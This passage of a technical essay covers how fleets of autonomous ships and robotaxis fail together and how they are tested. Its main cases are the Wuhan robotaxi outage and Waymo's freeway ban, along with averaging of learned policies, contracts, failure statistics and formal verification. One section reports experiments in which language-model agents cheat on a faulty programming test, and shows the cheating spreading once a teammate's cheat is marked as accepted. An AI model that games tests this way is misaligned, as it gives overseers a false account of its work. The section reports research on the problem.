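Reducing the number of questions works much better. Marking a blackout region does this by replacing thousands of nearly identical answers with one decision. But the cars then share that decision too, so if somebody marks the wrong region, every car there acts on the mistake.

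Triage leaves just as many cars waiting, but it can free the one in front of an ambulance first and delay the others by less than a minute. A person or system has to identify that car. Smith has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and speculates that one may have made the San Francisco delays worse. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so helpers may have to release them in a particular order, which can't be determined by a queue that treats each car separately.

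A local fallback limits how long the car waits for an answer, but the car asked because it was unsure, and a minute without an answer doesn't make the junction any safer. If there is room, pulling out of traffic is better than crossing. Otherwise the car stops in its lane, which some would not count as a minimal risk condition.

### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

From 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on major roads and elevated expressways across the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to the police report summarised in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026). The police attributed the stoppages to a "system failure", reported no injuries and continued to investigate.

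Other details come from less official sources. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* attributes the figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a news video, and the report that passengers were stuck for nearly two hours to local media. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. One passenger pressed the emergency help button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news report *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网, 2026).

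The usual explanation for the stoppage, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, is an inference by the press. A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states that the loss of contact triggered a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and reports several rear-end collisions. A police officer's remark in Financial News (2026) that about 100 cars lost their signals simultaneously fits this explanation, but a faulty command or software update sent to every car could look much the same to onlookers. According to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026), neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause by late July.

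If press reports are right, each car did what its designers intended. Stopping may be tolerable when one car loses its link on a quiet street, but it is a bad response when a hundred cars stop at once, some of them in the fast lanes of an elevated road with no easy way off.

In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits, which prevented companies from adding robotaxis, beginning new tests or expanding to other cities. Reuters could not immediately confirm the freeze, but its article *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* said the authorities had ordered local safety inspections. The review ended in late June, and permits gradually resumed in some cities by late July. By 3 August, Apollo Go was taking passengers again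 in parts of Wuhan after a break of about four months.

Chinese officials are also preparing a mandatory safety standard, which reached its final draft in June. According to the commentary, it would require a car to manage by itself when its link is unstable or remote help fails. This remedy is broader than Waymo's because it applies whatever caused the failure. Regulators would still need to check what happens when hundreds of cars use their local response together, since most will not find a space if they all look for one at the same kerb.

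### Taking a fleet off the freeway

A company can also withdraw its whole fleet from conditions that the vehicles handle badly. In the IMO's terms, it shrinks the operational envelope of every vehicle at once.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Its service on city streets continued.

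Unlike stopping, this kind of fallback strands nobody and doesn't require any vehicle to detect its own mistake. It would therefore help with the misread diver flag, an error that no monitor described so far reliably detects. Once people knew that a ship's model missed such flags, they could keep every ship with that model out of harbours where people dive.

The main drawback is that people have to discover the problem first, usually from an incident. Six days passed between the construction closure and the ban. The restriction also costs the company a lot of business, because robotaxis reach airports much more slowly on ordinary streets, as Koopman points out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The ban also matches the problem only roughly, since it covers many miles of freeway without construction but not the construction sites on city streets.

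Deciding when to return is even harder. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. It returned to the freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and four months later its cars were driving into a closure again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. This condition is sensible because a software update that seemed sufficient in July did not stop the cars from driving into a closure.

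### Adding a second ship to a remote centre

Ships will share helpers and networks too. Under paragraph 6.4.2 of the MASS Code, if the way a ship operates changes, the affected part of its risk assessment must be repeated. IMO gives the example of a remote operations centre approved to control one ship. If the centre adds a second, it "may be necessary" to review the assumptions behind the approval, and the flag state may decide how much work to require.

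"May" seems too weak. With one ship and one operator on duty, the ship never has to wait for another. With two ships, the second may have to wait for as long as the first keeps the operator busy. If *n* ships need help together, *m* operators are on duty and each ship occupies one operator for *T* minutes, the last ship waits

$$t = \left(\lceil n/m \rceil - 1\right) T$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If each ship takes 15 minutes, the second of two ships waits 15 minutes for a single operator. With ten ships and two operators, the last pair waits an hour, so each ship needs a fallback state that it can hold for at least that long. The ships also need enough room. An anchorage with space for four is a good refuge for any one of the ten, but not for all of them.

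The International Maritime Organization (IMO) covers parts of this problem. Each ship's own manning document should take fallback states into account, and a centre responsible for several ships also needs a master watchkeeping plan that every flag state involved has approved. Abnormal situations that concern more than one ship count as alarms. The data link should keep its full capacity after any single failure.

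As a security measure, each ship should enter a fallback state if an intruder compromises the control centre, unless people can take control from somewhere else. This is the right response for each ship, but it means that one break-in can stop the whole fleet. A second control centre would help only if it had enough operators and the intruder could not reach it through the same network.

Chapter 18 is the closest IMO comes to a rule for the whole fleet. Under it, neither the failure nor the recovery of a centre should create an unsafe state or an intolerable risk. Chapter 7 also calls for protection against foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, but only within the operational envelope of a single ship. An owner could therefore complete a sound assessment for every ship without checking whether the ships' fallback states are compatible.

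That check would fit well in the master plan. Before approving another ship, the flag states could ask the centre to simulate losing the link to all its ships at once, in its busiest waters and with its smallest night shift. The simulation should continue until every ship is under way again. Ships that all leave a crowded anchorage as soon as the link returns may get in each other's way, so the centre should release them one at a time.

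## Why learned behaviours that are safe alone can be unsafe together

Learned behaviours can conflict even when every sensor and link is working. The conflict can arise between ships, between parts of one ship, or inside a single model that learned from many good navigators.

### Averaging two safe routes into a collision

Suppose a rock lies dead ahead. In a company's records, half the navigators turned 20 degrees to port and half turned 20 degrees to starboard, and all of them passed safely. Engineers use these records for *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to reproduce what people did in each situation. A common training method minimises the average squared error between the model's turn *a* and the recorded turns:

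$$E(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-20)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a+20)^2 = a^2 + 400$$

The error is lowest at *a* = 0, which takes the ship straight into the rock. A model that always turned to port would miss the rock but have an error of 800, so by this measure the collision scores better than a safe turn. An uneven split is also dangerous. If three quarters of the navigators turned to port, the best fit would be 10 degrees to port, and a ship turning 500 metres from the rock would pass 87 metres from it instead of 171.

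Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, tested this on a simulated walking robot. They trained several policies (models that choose actions) on about 10,000 example routes around fixed obstacles. A planner with a complete map produced the routes, but the policies saw only the robot's immediate surroundings. On new maps, the two policies that predicted a single action collided in 80% and 85% of trials.

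Two policies that used the obvious remedy, a generative model that keeps the options apart and picks one at random, did no better, with collisions in 80% and 81% of trials. Peng and colleagues suspect that these policies kept changing sides. A ship that chose a side at random every second would head to port half the time and to starboard the other half, so on average it would still head for the rock. In driving, *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) describes a generative policy that could represent conflicting left and right turns but behaved inconsistently in complex city navigation.

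Committing to one side of an obstacle worked for the robot. In Peng and colleagues' own method, ordinary geometry software lists the gaps between obstacles, one network uses its previous choice as an input when picking a gap, and another network steers. With this method, the robot collided in 2.6% of trials on the new maps. A single network that received the list of gaps but did not have to pick one before steering reached the goal in only 11% of trials, so the list was not enough by itself. The researchers did not trace each collision to averaging or side-switching, and none of the obstacles moved.

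Generative models have another limit because they usually turn random numbers into actions by a continuous function. Some numbers between those that produce a port turn and those that produce a starboard turn must therefore produce a course in between. Suppose the turn depends on a random number from a standard bell curve and is capped at 20 degrees either way. If the turn changes by 10 degrees per unit, 68% of samples fall within 10 degrees of straight ahead. At 100 degrees per unit the share is 8%, and at 1,000 it is 0.8%. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this trade-off between keeping the function smooth and avoiding in-between actions. Techniques that keep a network smooth, which engineers often use to stabilise training, make in-between actions more common. On the paper's two hardest navigation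 tasks, each with 16 valid routes, generative models found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 37% to 52% of attempts.

Engineers can also select the data, for example by deleting every port turn. This is often sensible for encounters between ships, because the collision regulations require ships meeting head-on to turn to starboard. But the regulations don't fix the side on which to pass a rock in open water, and a model trained only on starboard turns has learned no alternative for when the water to starboard is too shallow.

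Standard tests rarely expose this problem. Datres and colleagues estimated that most of the simulation benchmarks they examined offer barely more than one option per situation, and simple regression remained competitive on them. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) found that generative policies succeed on common benchmarks because they compute actions in several supervised steps with added noise, not because they keep options separate. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a policy would get past the rock.

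### Pooling experience without pooling data

Companies may not want to send every camera image ashore. In *federated learning*, each ship trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting parameters (the numbers inside the model) to a server. The server then averages them, usually in proportion to the amount of data:

$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

Here *w*<sub>k</sub> is the set of parameters from ship *k*, *n*<sub>k</sub> is its number of examples, and *N* is the total. If the model's only parameter were the size of the turn, a ship that had learned +20 and one that had learned −20 would produce a shared model that goes straight ahead. With millions of parameters, the result is much harder to predict.

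Averaging can also lose what a ship learned if that ship contributed little data. Suppose nine ships each contribute 10,000 images from harbours without divers, and a tenth contributes 1,000 images from a harbour full of them. The tenth ship has a weight of 1.1%, so the average may lose most of what it learned about diver flags. Weighting every ship equally raises the tenth ship's weight to 10%, but also gives 10% to any ship with a badly aligned camera.

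The server can guard against bad contributions by taking the median of the ships' parameters or discarding those that differ most from the rest. But the parameters from the diving harbour ship also differ from the rest, so either method could suppress what that ship has learned. Nobody ashore can check the images to tell whether a contribution is bad or just unusual, because the images never leave the ship. It is safer for the ships to test each merged model on their own local data before any of them installs it, and for a ship in unusual waters to keep its own version if the merged one does worse there.

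### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

A stable controller brings errors back to zero. Control engineers have long known that switching between two stable controllers can make the errors grow. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) contains a small example with two errors, *x* and *y*, whose rates of change are:

$$\text{Controller 1: } \dot x = -0.2x - 2y,\quad \dot y = x - 0.2y$$
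$$\text{Controller 2: } \dot x = -0.2x - y,\quad \dot y = 2x - 0.2y$$

On a graph of *x* against *y*, either controller alone moves the errors around the origin in a shrinking, flattened spiral, which is wide for controller 1 and tall for controller 2. The table shows the distance from the origin during one turn, starting at 1 on the *x* axis. In the last column, controller 2 acts while the errors move from the *x* axis to the *y* axis, and controller 1 acts while they move from the *y* axis to the *x* axis.

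| Quarter turns | Controller 1 alone | Controller 2 alone | Switching at each axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 1.64 |

After five turns, the distance is about 0.01 with either controller alone and 12 with switching. Each controller lets the distance grow during part of its cycle and later shrinks it by more, but this switching pattern uses each controller only while the distance is growing. *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems* (2023) describes the general worst case as always following whichever system points outwards.

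Any switching pattern is safe if engineers can find one energy-like quantity that both controllers always reduce. No such quantity exists in the example, but the system is stable if it switches only in two small regions, one for each direction. A minimum time between switches also keeps it stable. A switch can multiply the distance by at most √2 before the decay is counted, so staying with each controller for more than ln(√2)/0.2 ≈ 1.73 time units, or about two fifths of a turn, is enough. This is another reason for a safety layer to wait before it returns control to the learned controller. With learned controllers, however, engineers don't have two short equations from which to calculate the waiting time.

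### An improvement that removes a margin

Parts can also conflict when only one of them changes. Suppose a perception model reports distances that are 10% too short, and a planner trained on its output starts to turn the ship when the reported distance to an obstacle falls to 900 metres. The true distance is then 1,000 metres. If engineers install a perception model that reports distances correctly but don't change the planner, the ship will start its turn 100 metres closer to the obstacle. The 200-metre ship in the earlier examples may need 900 metres to turn through 90 degrees, which would leave it no margin.

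Retraining the planner would fix this simple case, but retraining doesn't always help. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) shows that improving one model can worsen the models that use its output, even after engineers retrain all of them, and gives an example from a system that detects cars and pedestrians.

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of behaviours. Fifty behaviours form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of a hidden conflict, the chance of having none would be 0.999<sup>1,225</sup>, or 29%. Many pairs never interact in practice, and good design prevents others from interacting. But whenever engineers update one behaviour, they need to reconsider all 49 pairs that include it.

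### Ships that react to one another

Two ships approach head-on, and each wants to pass 200 metres to the side of the other without a longer detour than necessary. Each one assumes that the other will hold its course, so it corrects the whole shortfall by itself. If only one ship does this, the separation goes from 0 to 200 metres and stays there. If both do it at the same moment, the separation becomes 400 metres. Both then see 200 metres too much and return to their original tracks, so they are on a collision course again. With *s* as the separation and *k* as the share of the error that each ship corrects, the next separation is

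$$s' = s + 2k\,(200 - s)$$

At *k* = 1 this alternates between 0 and 400 for as long as there is room. At *k* = ½ it settles in one step, but a ship meeting one that doesn't react corrects only half the error at first. In a crossing, the collision regulations avoid this problem by requiring one ship to give way and the other to hold its course, though these duties can conflict with more than two ships.

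In *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) used simulated Amsterdam canals to test planners that assume other vessels will hold their course. At one canal junction, these planners failed in 2 of 100 runs with two vessels and in 4 of 20 runs with four. Across three maps with four vessels, 18 of 60 runs ended in a deadlock or collision. When each vessel instead planned a joint manoeuvre for itself and its neighbours, all 60 runs succeeded, even without communication. However, this joint planner assumes the other vessels have the same aims, which was true here because they all ran the same software.

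Following the collision regulations (COLREGs) does not guarantee that ships keep a safe distance. *Interaction between COLREG-compliant collision avoidance systems in a multiple MASS scenario* (Zaccone and Martelli, 2023) gave two ships the same rule-following planner and ran six scenarios 2,000 times each. The ships stayed at least half a nautical mile apart in 92% to 99% of runs. In the worst overtaking run they came within 0.01 nautical miles (19 metres), because ships travelling side by side at similar speeds stay close for a long time.

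Neither of those planners was learned. The best evidence on learned policies comes from *JaxNaviSim* (Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues, 2026), which presents a simulator of the Singapore Strait built from about 141 million AIS records. *JaxNaviSim* compares runs in which a policy steered one ship through recorded traffic with runs in which copies of it steered every qualifying large cargo ship and tanker. The table gives the share of steered ships that collided. The imitation policy learned from recorded voyages, and the trial-and-error policy learned from rewards.

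| Area | Imitation: one ship | Imitation: all | Trial and error: one ship | Trial and error: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection 1 | 7% | 13% | 14% | 65% |
| Intersection 2 | 5% | 10% | 28% | 57% |
| Eastern lanes | 10% | 14% | 9% | 68% |
| Western lanes | 8% | 11% | 5% | 56% |

All these rates are far too high for real ships, but the comparison is still useful. The increase for imitation may need no special explanation. When every ship runs the policy, each one suffers from the others' mistakes as well as its own, which could roughly double its rate. (On the other hand, recorded ships can't move out of the way, and steered ones can.)

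Simple addition can't explain the elevenfold increase for the trial-and-error policy in the western lanes. With one ship, this policy looked safer than imitation there, but it strayed about 890 metres from the recorded track on average, against 73 metres for imitation. It had probably learned to avoid traffic by going where the recorded ships did not, which stops working once every ship goes there. The share of ships that reached their destination hardly changed, from 99.7% with one ship to 99.5% with all of them, so a test that counted only arrivals would have missed the problem.

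A third policy also learned by trial and error, but with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy. When it controlled every ship, collision rates stayed between 7% and 14%. Keeping ships with learned policies predictable therefore seems to help, though only 43% of the ships under this third policy reached their destinations in the western lanes.

Pham and colleagues also built a safety layer that cut collisions by more than 90% in anchorages, where one steered ship moved among mostly stationary ones. The layer predicts that neighbouring ships will keep their course and speed. In one anchorage it removed 98% of collisions with anchored ships but only 76% of those with moving ships. The canal results suggest that its predictions would be less accurate if every ship were reacting to the others.

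### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

Experiments on language-model agents provide separate evidence that testing agents individually can miss what happens in a group. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on *reward hacking*, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited writing code to get around the test, but agents could report the fault.

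In the model that Vaid used most, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

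Several results limit how much these figures show:

- In the first round, 33% of team agents cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they received that sentence.
- Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.
- Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.
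- When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

The general lesson applies to vehicles because each agent's input includes the behaviour of other agents, which a test of one agent alone leaves out. The mechanism mostly doesn't apply, because ships avoiding each other don't read one another's work or see it marked as accepted, and a navigation model that has stopped learning can't learn a behaviour from a passing ship.

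The closest parallel is a fleet that learns from its own logs. Suppose one ship arrives early by cutting through a restricted area, and its voyage is logged as a success. If engineers train the next model on successful voyages, the log serves the same purpose as the acceptance label, and the shortcut can spread to every ship. This risk is plausible, but Vaid's experiments don't measure it. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a fleet, that would mean checking how a ship completed its voyage before adding the voyage to the training data.

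### Stating what each part assumes

Nobody can test every combination of parts and ships, so engineers try to reason about the parts separately. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part has a contract, which states what the part needs from its surroundings and what it delivers in return. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) uses a basic rule that can be written as

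$$\frac{M_1 \models (A \Rightarrow P) \qquad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}$$

The engineers check the two statements above the line, and the statement below it follows from them. In the earlier quay example, *M*<sub>1</sub> is the braking system, *M*<sub>2</sub> is perception, and *P* is the requirement that the vessel stop before the quay. The assumption *A* is that the measured distance is never wrong by more than five metres. If the braking system meets *P* whenever *A* holds, and perception always satisfies *A*, the vessel stops in time.

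Contracts reduce the problem of checking 1,225 pairs, because engineers can check each part against its own contract and then only the connections that exist. They would also have helped with the perception update. If the contract had required distances to be correct within 2%, the old model would have failed it, and nobody would have trained a planner to depend on its error. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this approach because building and verifying a faithful model of a whole system is generally impractical.

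Finding a suitable *A* is the hard part. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the controller and the vehicle's dynamics, where established methods work, from the sensor and learned perception, which are hard to analyse precisely. Engineers can often work out what the controller requires from perception, but it is much harder to state when perception will meet that requirement. It will do so when the images are sufficiently like the training images, but nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixels. As with the diver flag, written limits on visibility or daylight are not enough.

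A narrower assumption makes a contract easier to meet but less useful. Under the definition in *ScenicProver* (2025), a run satisfies a contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. A run in which the assumption is false therefore satisfies the contract even if the ship hits the quay.

*ScenicProver* also allows contracts that hold with a certain probability. If perception and braking each meet their contracts in 99.9% of runs, both do so in at least 99.8%. But these figures depend on the situations in which engineers measured them. A new planner that steers closer to the shore changes the camera's images, so the perception figure may no longer apply, even though the perception model is unchanged.

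Contracts between ships are harder still, because one company can't check another's software. In *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), simulated ships that all used the same rule-following model never collided in 2,000 dangerous encounters. In another 2,000, where the other vessel did not always react as the rules require, 3% to 4% ended in a collision. A ship that assumes the worst of every neighbour doesn't have to rely on others following the rules, but this approach lengthened the routes in the small-boat simulations.

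## What testing and proof can show

Showing that a contract holds in 99.9% of test runs requires doing those runs. Testing for the rare failures that matter most at sea takes a very large number of them.

### Thirty-seven years without a failure

Suppose a ship fails at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of no failure in *n* hours is then *e*<sup>−λn</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

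$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a system fails less than once per million hours takes three million hours of operation without a failure. Ten ships that each sail 8,000 hours a year would need about 37 years. If they had one failure, they would need 4.7 million hours, or 59 years.

The bound also assumes that the ships, their software and their surroundings stay the same. For example, a model that misses every diver flag can operate for a long time without an accident in waters where nobody dives.

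Testing against one known hazard is much quicker, because the same formula applies approximately to encounters with that hazard. Detecting about 300 diver flags without a miss would show a miss rate below 1%. The harbour test set of Christensen and colleagues had ten flags, so even a perfect score would have been compatible with a miss rate of 26%. The 300 flags have to differ in distance, angle and light, because 300 frames from one video provide little more evidence than one frame.

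### What survives retraining

Retraining changes the model's parameters, so hours sailed with the old version are evidence about a different model. If engineers retrain every month, the ten ships collect about 6,700 hours per version. A month without failures then shows only that the failure rate is below one in 2,200 hours.

Earlier tests of the engine, rudder and backup controller still count if the update changes neither them nor their inputs. Engineers can also replay old sensor recordings through the new model. If it produces the same labels as before, the rest of the ship would have acted the same way, and the old record still applies to those situations. Where the labels differ, the ship might have taken another course, and the recording doesn't contain what its camera would have recorded on that course.

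Evidence can also stop applying without any retraining, for instance when the ship moves to new waters or a new planner changes the images the camera captures.

### What 270 million miles show

Waymo has far more experience than any autonomous ship. It has analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It calculates that they were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, those miles amount to 13.5 million hours of driving, and the ten ships would need about 170 years to collect as many hours.

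Human drivers injure people often enough that chance can't explain such a large difference over so many miles. The exact percentage depends on which human drivers are used for comparison, but the record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries in ordinary driving on the roads they use.

The fleet's driving record is much weaker evidence about rare fallbacks. In the San Francisco blackout, 829 cars faced the same event on the same day, so they provide closer to one observation than to 829 of how the fleet copes with a blackout. The count of injury crashes also leaves out failures such as a car delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes. Even if some type of event had never happened in 270 million miles, the 3/*n* bound would still allow a rate of one every 90 million miles.

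The miles also come from more than one version of the software. California barred the cars from freeways in the same month that Fortune reported the analysis. The two are compatible because a fleet can have a very good average and still handle construction closures badly.

### Searching for failures

Instead of waiting for failures, engineers can have software look for them in simulation. Torben and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic*, wrote the requirements for a ship in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. Software can then score each simulated run by how well it meets a requirement. If a ship must stay at least 200 metres from another, the score is

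$$\rho = \min_t d(t) - 200$$

where *d*(*t*) is the distance at time *t*. A negative score is a violation.

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untested encounter from similar ones, along with an uncertainty σ. One common way to choose the next simulation is to take the encounter with the lowest plausible score, which is the prediction minus 2σ. These numbers are invented:

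| Untested encounter | Predicted score | σ | Lowest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 150 m | 20 m | 110 m |
| Overtaking | 90 m | 10 m | 70 m |
| Crossing | 120 m | 80 m | −40 m |

The software simulates the crossing next, even though overtaking has a lower predicted score. If the lowest plausible score for every encounter eventually becomes positive, the testers can stop with some confidence. That confidence depends on similar encounters having similar scores, which is doubtful for a learned model whose label can flip after a small change in the image.

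Newer methods train the other ships to create dangerous situations. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to control two ships that try to make a third ship crash despite its collision-avoidance system. Each attacker can choose up to five new waypoints. The rewards favour interception but discourage abrupt turns, so that the attackers move somewhat like real traffic.

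Over five training runs, the best method caused a collision in an average of 67 of 100 traffic cases. This figure doesn't measure the system's failure rate in service, because real ships don't try to collide with each other. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable for any navigator, so engineers need to check each one before attributing it to the software.

The remaining third of the cases do not prove safety either, because a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. Sitorus and colleagues compared three learning methods. In one case, only the method with the lowest average found a collision; in another, the other two methods found one and it did not.

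To estimate a real failure rate, engineers would have to correct for how much more common the search makes dangerous traffic. That factor is hard to determine. If the search made every one of these encounters 10,000 times as likely as in service, 67 collisions in 100 runs would correspond to about one collision in 15,000 real encounters.

The method treats the collision-avoidance system as a black box, so a flag state could in principle test a company's software without seeing its code. A training run took about five days or more on 64 processor cores, but the trained attackers can be adapted to each software update with further training.

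Search can also serve other purposes. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) looks for routes that make a vessel adapt its own behaviour. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses failures to train the controller. This is useful, but engineers then need fresh scenarios for the final test because the controller has already been trained on the old ones.

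### From the simulator to the sea

Testing in a simulator can produce failures that would not happen at sea and miss some that would. The vessel model may turn more readily than the real vessel, as did the one used in the shield that Cui and colleagues tested on a 17-ton vessel. Simulated camera images may lack glare, spray and half-furled flags. Simulated ships also behave only as programmers specified.

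Model basins are a step between the two. *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025) describes physical trials in which a scaled model vessel docked under a controller with formal safety guarantees. In the testbed's simulator, other researchers ran a monitor that predicts whether a vessel will follow a written navigation rule, while allowing for errors in the vessel model.

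A small model ship in a test basin moves through real water, but the basin has no harbour traffic or divers. The model also moves on a shorter timescale. By the usual scaling rule for waves, time shrinks with the square root of length, so a 1:50 model rolls and turns in about a seventh of the time the full-size ship takes. A one-second computing delay in the basin is therefore equivalent to a delay of about seven seconds at sea.

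Engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and reality by repeating the same turns and stops in the simulator and at sea. The gap in perception is harder to measure, because nobody has a list of everything a simulated image leaves out.

IMO's MASS Code recommends model tests or simulations before full-scale trials. A ship may start operating during its trials under a provisional certificate, for a period and in an area that the flag state sets. It should then have extra protection, such as a different mode of operation from the final design. For example, a ship intended to sail with no one on board might keep a crew.

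### Proving a fact about a neural network

Formal verification covers every input in a defined range, including those that no test has tried. Suppose a tiny network decides whether a ship should slow down. Its inputs are the distance to an obstacle, *r*, in hundreds of metres, and the closing speed, *v*, in metres per second. It computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ v + r - 5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ r - 3), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2$$

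and the ship slows down if *s* is positive. The engineers want to prove that it always does so at distances of 400 to 800 metres and closing speeds of 5 to 6 m/s.

With *r* from 4 to 8 and *v* from 5 to 6, *h*<sub>1</sub> lies between 4 and 9 and *h*<sub>2</sub> between 1 and 5. So *s* lies somewhere between 4 − 5 = −1 and 9 − 1 = 8, which settles nothing. The calculation is too cautious because it combines the smallest *h*<sub>1</sub> with the largest *h*<sub>2</sub>, although these occur at different distances. The remedy is to split the range:

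| Distance | *h*<sub>1</sub> | *h*<sub>2</sub> | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 to 600 m | 4 to 7 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| 600 to 800 m | 6 to 9 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 6 |

In both halves *s* is at least 1, so the ship slows down for all of the infinitely many combinations, something no number of tests could establish.

Larger networks need many more splits because each neuron of this type is either on or off, and in the worst case every neuron whose state is uncertain doubles the number of cases. In 2017, researchers verified properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. Since 2022, VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, has included tasks on an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone therefore no longer prevents verification, but those tasks cover only small changes to particular images.

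A tool might prove that the label for a photograph of a person in the water stays "person" if no pixel changes by more than 1%. That rules out some fragile behaviour, but the proof doesn't cover a photograph of the same person from another angle, because most of its pixels differ by much more. The proof also doesn't show whether the original label was right. A tool could prove that the label for the buoy with the diver flag stays "buoy" under the same small changes, whether or not that label is correct.

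To prove that a model recognises every person in the water, engineers would need a formula that identifies every image of such a person. Heads, arms, waves and lifejackets vary too much in appearance for anyone to write this formula, and engineers who had it would have little need for the learned model. Engineers can instead use a program that generates such images, but the proof then covers only the images it can generate.

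Formal proof therefore suits the parts of a ship, such as a braking rule or a small controller, whose inputs are physical quantities. As with the runtime safety layers, the proof does not establish whether those quantities are correct.

### Testing the fallback itself

A ship may need a particular fallback state only a few times a year, so ordinary voyages reveal little about whether it works. Engineers can create the need themselves by *fault injection*, in which they deliberately introduce faults and watch the response. IMO's guidance on test plans includes unexpected inputs, bad timing, system faults and fallback states. For a ship with a learned model, the tests should include wrong answers as well as broken parts:

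| Injected fault | Desired response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The camera image freezes | The ship stops using the camera and slows down | Seconds until the alarm |
| The satellite position drifts slowly | The ship notices a mismatch with radar | Position error when it notices |
| The link drops during a handover | The ship keeps control and enters a fallback state | Any time when nobody had control |
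| A thruster fails while the ship holds position | The ship moves to its next fallback state | Distance drifted in between |
| The model labels a diver flag as a buoy with 99% confidence | Another system or a person notices | How close the ship passes to the marker |

Most designs in this field would probably fail the last test, which is a good reason to run it, with a dummy marker and nobody in the water.

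Remote operators need testing too. The IMO wants them to take an active part in validation, in realistic scenarios, before the system gets its certificates. Drills should continue once the system is in service. Some should come without warning, including on the night shift, because operators respond faster when they expect an alarm.

Repeated trials give a success rate for each step. If a ship enters a fallback state correctly in all 59 of 59 varied trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 95%. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 trials, all successful. Engineers should count entering, holding and recovering separately, because if each step works 99% of the time, all three work together only 97% of the time.

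Testing the fallback separately also gets around some of the statistical limit. Suppose a ship needs its fallback twice a year and the fallback fails one time in 100. That is one failure in 50 years, or more than 400,000 hours. Ten ships would have to sail for 15 years without a fallback failure to demonstrate that rate in normal service. If each ship ran a drill every two weeks, they could complete 300 trials in about 14 months.

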